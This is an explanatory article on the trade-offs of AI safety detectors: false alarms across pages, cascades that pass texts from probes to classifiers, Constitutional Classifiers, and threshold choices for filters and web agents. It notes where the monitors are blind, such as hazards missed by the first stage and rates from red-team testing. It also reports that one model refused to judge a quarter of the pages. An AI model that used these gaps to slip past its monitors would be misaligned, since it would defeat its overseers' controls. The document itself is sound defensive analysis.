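If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless chunks, and one flagged chunk is enough to flag a page, it will wrongly flag about 9.5% of harmless 20-chunk pages (1 − 0.995<sup>20</sup>, assuming independent errors). To keep the page rate at 1%, the operator would need a rate of about 0.05% per chunk. That would require a higher threshold, so the classifier would miss more hazardous chunks.

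Errors on the same page are probably not independent. A detector that wrongly flags one paragraph of a virology lecture as dangerous know-how may well flag the next one too. False alarms would then be concentrated on fewer pages, so fewer than 9.5% of pages would have one. Long pages on subjects like virology would be affected most.

Running several detectors on the same text has a similar effect. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a test of prompt-injection detectors for web agents, combined five text detectors and flagged a text if any of them did. The combination wrongly flagged 2.48% of harmless comments and issue reports. This is exactly the sum of the five separate rates, so no two detectors wrongly flagged the same text. At that rate, a forum page with 20 harmless comments would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. Requiring a majority of the detectors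 to agree eliminated the false alarms but reduced the share of attacks caught from 31% to 6%.

Averaging the scores over the whole text instead can hide a short hazardous passage. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared ways of combining a probe's scores for individual tokens. The probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained the three probes in the table on short prompts, then tested them on short prompts and on prompts filled with computer code. The harmless code-filled prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

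| How the probe combined its scores | Short harmless prompts flagged | Very long harmless prompts flagged | Harmful requests missed in long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Highest scores anywhere in the prompt | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The first two probes did equally well on short harmless prompts, so testing only on those would not have shown how many long ones each would wrongly flag. The probe that used the highest scores is an extreme case. Four others that combined scores the same way flagged between 2% and 44% of the long harmless prompts.

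Averaging over a few neighbouring tokens worked much better, because it keeps one odd token from triggering a flag by itself and distant harmless text from diluting a hazardous passage's score. Training on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

### Sending only some pages to a better detector

A cascade is a chain of detectors in which a cheap one decides which texts a costlier one reads. If the cheap detector costs *c*<sub>1</sub> per page and passes on a fraction *f* of pages to a detector that costs *c*<sub>2</sub>, the average cost per page is

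*c*<sub>1</sub> + *f* × *c*<sub>2</sub>.

O'Brien and colleagues ran their classifier only on the 8.42% of documents that contained at least two terms from their word list, which cut the classifier's work about twelvefold.

False alarms from the lightweight first detector only add computation, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out, so the imaginary topic detector would do this job very well. It would miss nothing and would pass on 7.5% to 14.5% of pages for further checking, depending on the collection. OpenAI runs small classifiers before its reasoning model for much the same purpose.

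The second detector in a cascade checks only the pages that the first one flags, so the cascade's recall can't exceed the first detector's. Suppose a word list checks the million pages from the earlier example and flags 84,200, including 80 of the 100 hazardous ones. A classifier with a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 1% on the flagged pages would find 78 hazards and raise about 841 false alarms. Compared with the classifier alone, the cascade would raise precision from 1% to 8.5% and cut review time from 337 hours to 31, but it would miss 22 hazards instead of two. It would probably also raise more than 841 false alarms, because the harmless pages that the list flags tend to sound dangerous.

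When a cascade starts with a word list, the learned classifier therefore never receives the hazardous pages that the list misses, such as a cruel post without rude words. The operator might not notice, since the classifier's results would cover only pages with listed words. To estimate roughly how much the list misses, the operator could also send the classifier a random 1% of the pages that the list clears. In this example, that would add about 9,200 pages, or 11%, to the classifier's workload.

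Whether an operator needs such a compromise depends on the price of the better detector. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports the costs of a cascade that searches computer-security logs for signs of an attack. Each day, cheap detectors reduced 422,509 events to 85 alerts for a language model to check. The cheap detectors cost $0.0001 a day. One language model cost $0.07 a day, or roughly $0.0008 per call, and another cost $0.76, or roughly $0.009 per call.

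At those prices, having a language model judge each of O'Brien and colleagues' 410 million main training documents would cost between $330,000 and $3.7 million. Judging only the 8.42% that contained listed terms would cost between $28,000 and $310,000. These estimates are rough because the prices come from security alerts, which differ in length from web pages. The researchers' computing contract for training all their models was $476,000, so they probably could not have afforded to run a large language model on every document.

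A small classifier needed much less computation. Running ModernBERT on the documents with listed terms took about 0.25% of the computation used to train one model. Running it on every document would have taken about 3%, or less if the flagged documents were longer than average. The word list therefore saved little computation relative to training, and dropping it would have removed the limit it put on recall.

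Filtering looks less favourable when measured in processor time. The run used 80 graphics processors for a day and a half, or about 2,900 processor-hours, which is nearly a fifth of the time needed to train one model. If the classifier accounted for most of that, running it on everything would have taken longer than the training. The filtering could still be worthwhile, because a developer can use the filtered data for many models.

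### Constitutional Classifiers

In a cascade, the detector that needs less compute can also be a learned model. Anthropic developed such a system, called Constitutional Classifiers, to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described an earlier version without a cascade. They began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. They used language models to write training examples for the classifier from this list, then to translate and paraphrase them for variety. The developers can respond to a new hazard by editing the list and generating new examples.

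One classifier checked each user's prompt, and another scored Claude's answer after every token and stopped it once the score passed a threshold. In an evaluation focused on chemical weapons, the classifiers increased refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the computation needed by running a probe first. The probe adds little computation because it reuses activations that Claude has already computed while writing its answer. They estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token. Even a separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

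At each token, the probe multiplies the activations from all of Claude's layers by learned weights and adds up the results. A higher total means that the exchange is more likely to be harmful. The probe keeps a running average, so one unusual token has little effect. If the average passes a threshold, a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the whole exchange, meaning the user's prompt and the answer so far. The system then calculates

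final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the probe gives a chemistry student's question a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −4. The final score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−4) = −0.7. If the system refuses only questions that score above 0, Claude continues its answer.

To compare detectors fairly, Cunningham and colleagues set each one's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. Hardly any of those conversations are likely to involve weapons, so every detector had about the same false positive rate and could be judged by how many harmful exchanges it caught. On about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to get past the safeguards, the probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

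In December 2025 Anthropic tested the full cascade on live traffic in shadow mode, which records what the system would refuse but doesn't affect users. Of every million exchanges, the probe sent about 55,000 (5.5%) to the larger classifier, and the system would have refused 500 (0.05%). The table compares this system with three others the researchers built.

| System | Computation (2025 design = 100) | Live traffic refused |
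|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers, as in 2025 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads every exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade that starts with a small language model | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system built by Cunningham and colleagues improved more clearly on computation than on refusals. It needed about one-fortieth of the computation of the single classifier. They emphasise that the refusal rate fell to 0.05% from the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%, and two of the systems that needed more computation refused less than the final one.

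The cascade formula explains most of that saving. The small language model uses a third as much compute as the large classifier and passes on about 10% of exchanges, so the cascade that starts with it uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the large classifier on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of exchanges, so its cascade uses about 0.055 times as much. The first cascade therefore uses roughly eight times as much compute as the second, as the researchers report. Much of the remaining saving came from a large classifier that needed a third as much compute as its predecessor.

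The cascade still can't catch hazardous text that the probe misses. Testers found one serious weakness in the cascade in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the 2025 design. At the older rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The cheaper cascade is therefore probably no weaker than the 2025 design, but there is little evidence that it is stronger.

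The overall refusal rate is low, but it could be much higher for some users. If 1% of exchanges were about chemistry or biology and all the refusals occurred in them, 5% of those exchanges would end in a refusal.

The Google DeepMind cascade that Kramár and colleagues describe relies more on the probe, which clears prompts with low scores and flags those with high scores. Gemini judges only the uncertain ones in between. This had a lower weighted error than asking Gemini 2.5 Flash about every prompt, although the margins of error overlap widely, and it cost about a fiftieth as much. Skipping Gemini for high scores saves money, but then nothing corrects the probe when it gives a harmless prompt a high score.

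### Choosing which errors to accept

An operator who can estimate the harm of each type of error can calculate the threshold. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, flagging a text does less expected harm than passing it when its probability of being hazardous exceeds 1 / (*k* + 1). If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold should be 10%. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold should be 80%.

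Losing a harmless training document usually does little damage, so a developer can set a very low threshold for removing documents. O'Brien and colleagues set their classifier's threshold at 0.0105. If its scores were accurate probabilities, that choice would imply that missing a hazardous document is about 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one.

A platform that deletes posts has more reason to avoid false alarms. At the 0.29% base rate of hateful tweets that Tonneau and colleagues found, if a detector caught 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, only about 19% of the deleted tweets would be hateful. Posts that encourage suicide may justify a lower threshold than insults do, because someone could die if the detector misses one.

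Weights on error rates can be misleading when attacks are rare. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds, they weighted the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the share of attacks missed. If only one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, this weighting still treats one missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as one false alarm, because each percentage point of false alarms affects about 10,000 times as many prompts as a percentage point of misses.

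For an AI agent, false alarms add up over a task. *WAInjectBench* suggests that an agent could stop using a website if a detector flags anything on it. The table shows how often an agent that opened 20 clean pages would get at least one false alarm, if errors were independent and occurred at the rates Chen and colleagues measured on HTML pages.

| Detector | False alarms per page | At least one in 20 pages |
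|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' small detector | 1.35% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.0% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.3% | 95% |

The small detector's false positive rate rises to 7.4% when it reads the same pages in Markdown, a simpler text format, and its chance of at least one false alarm rises to 79%. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge between 25% and 30% of the pages, depending on the format. Counting those refusals as flags raises its false positive rate on HTML from 6.5% to 23.6%.

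Checks also keep the user waiting. In the security-log cascade, one language model took 0.9 seconds per call and the other took 6.1 seconds. Checking 20 pages one after another would add 18 seconds to the task with the faster model and about two minutes with the slower one.

The right threshold for an agent also depends on what it can do next. An operator could use a high threshold while the agent compares hotels and a much lower one before it spends money, because a needless interruption at that point harms the user far less than a fraudulent payment.
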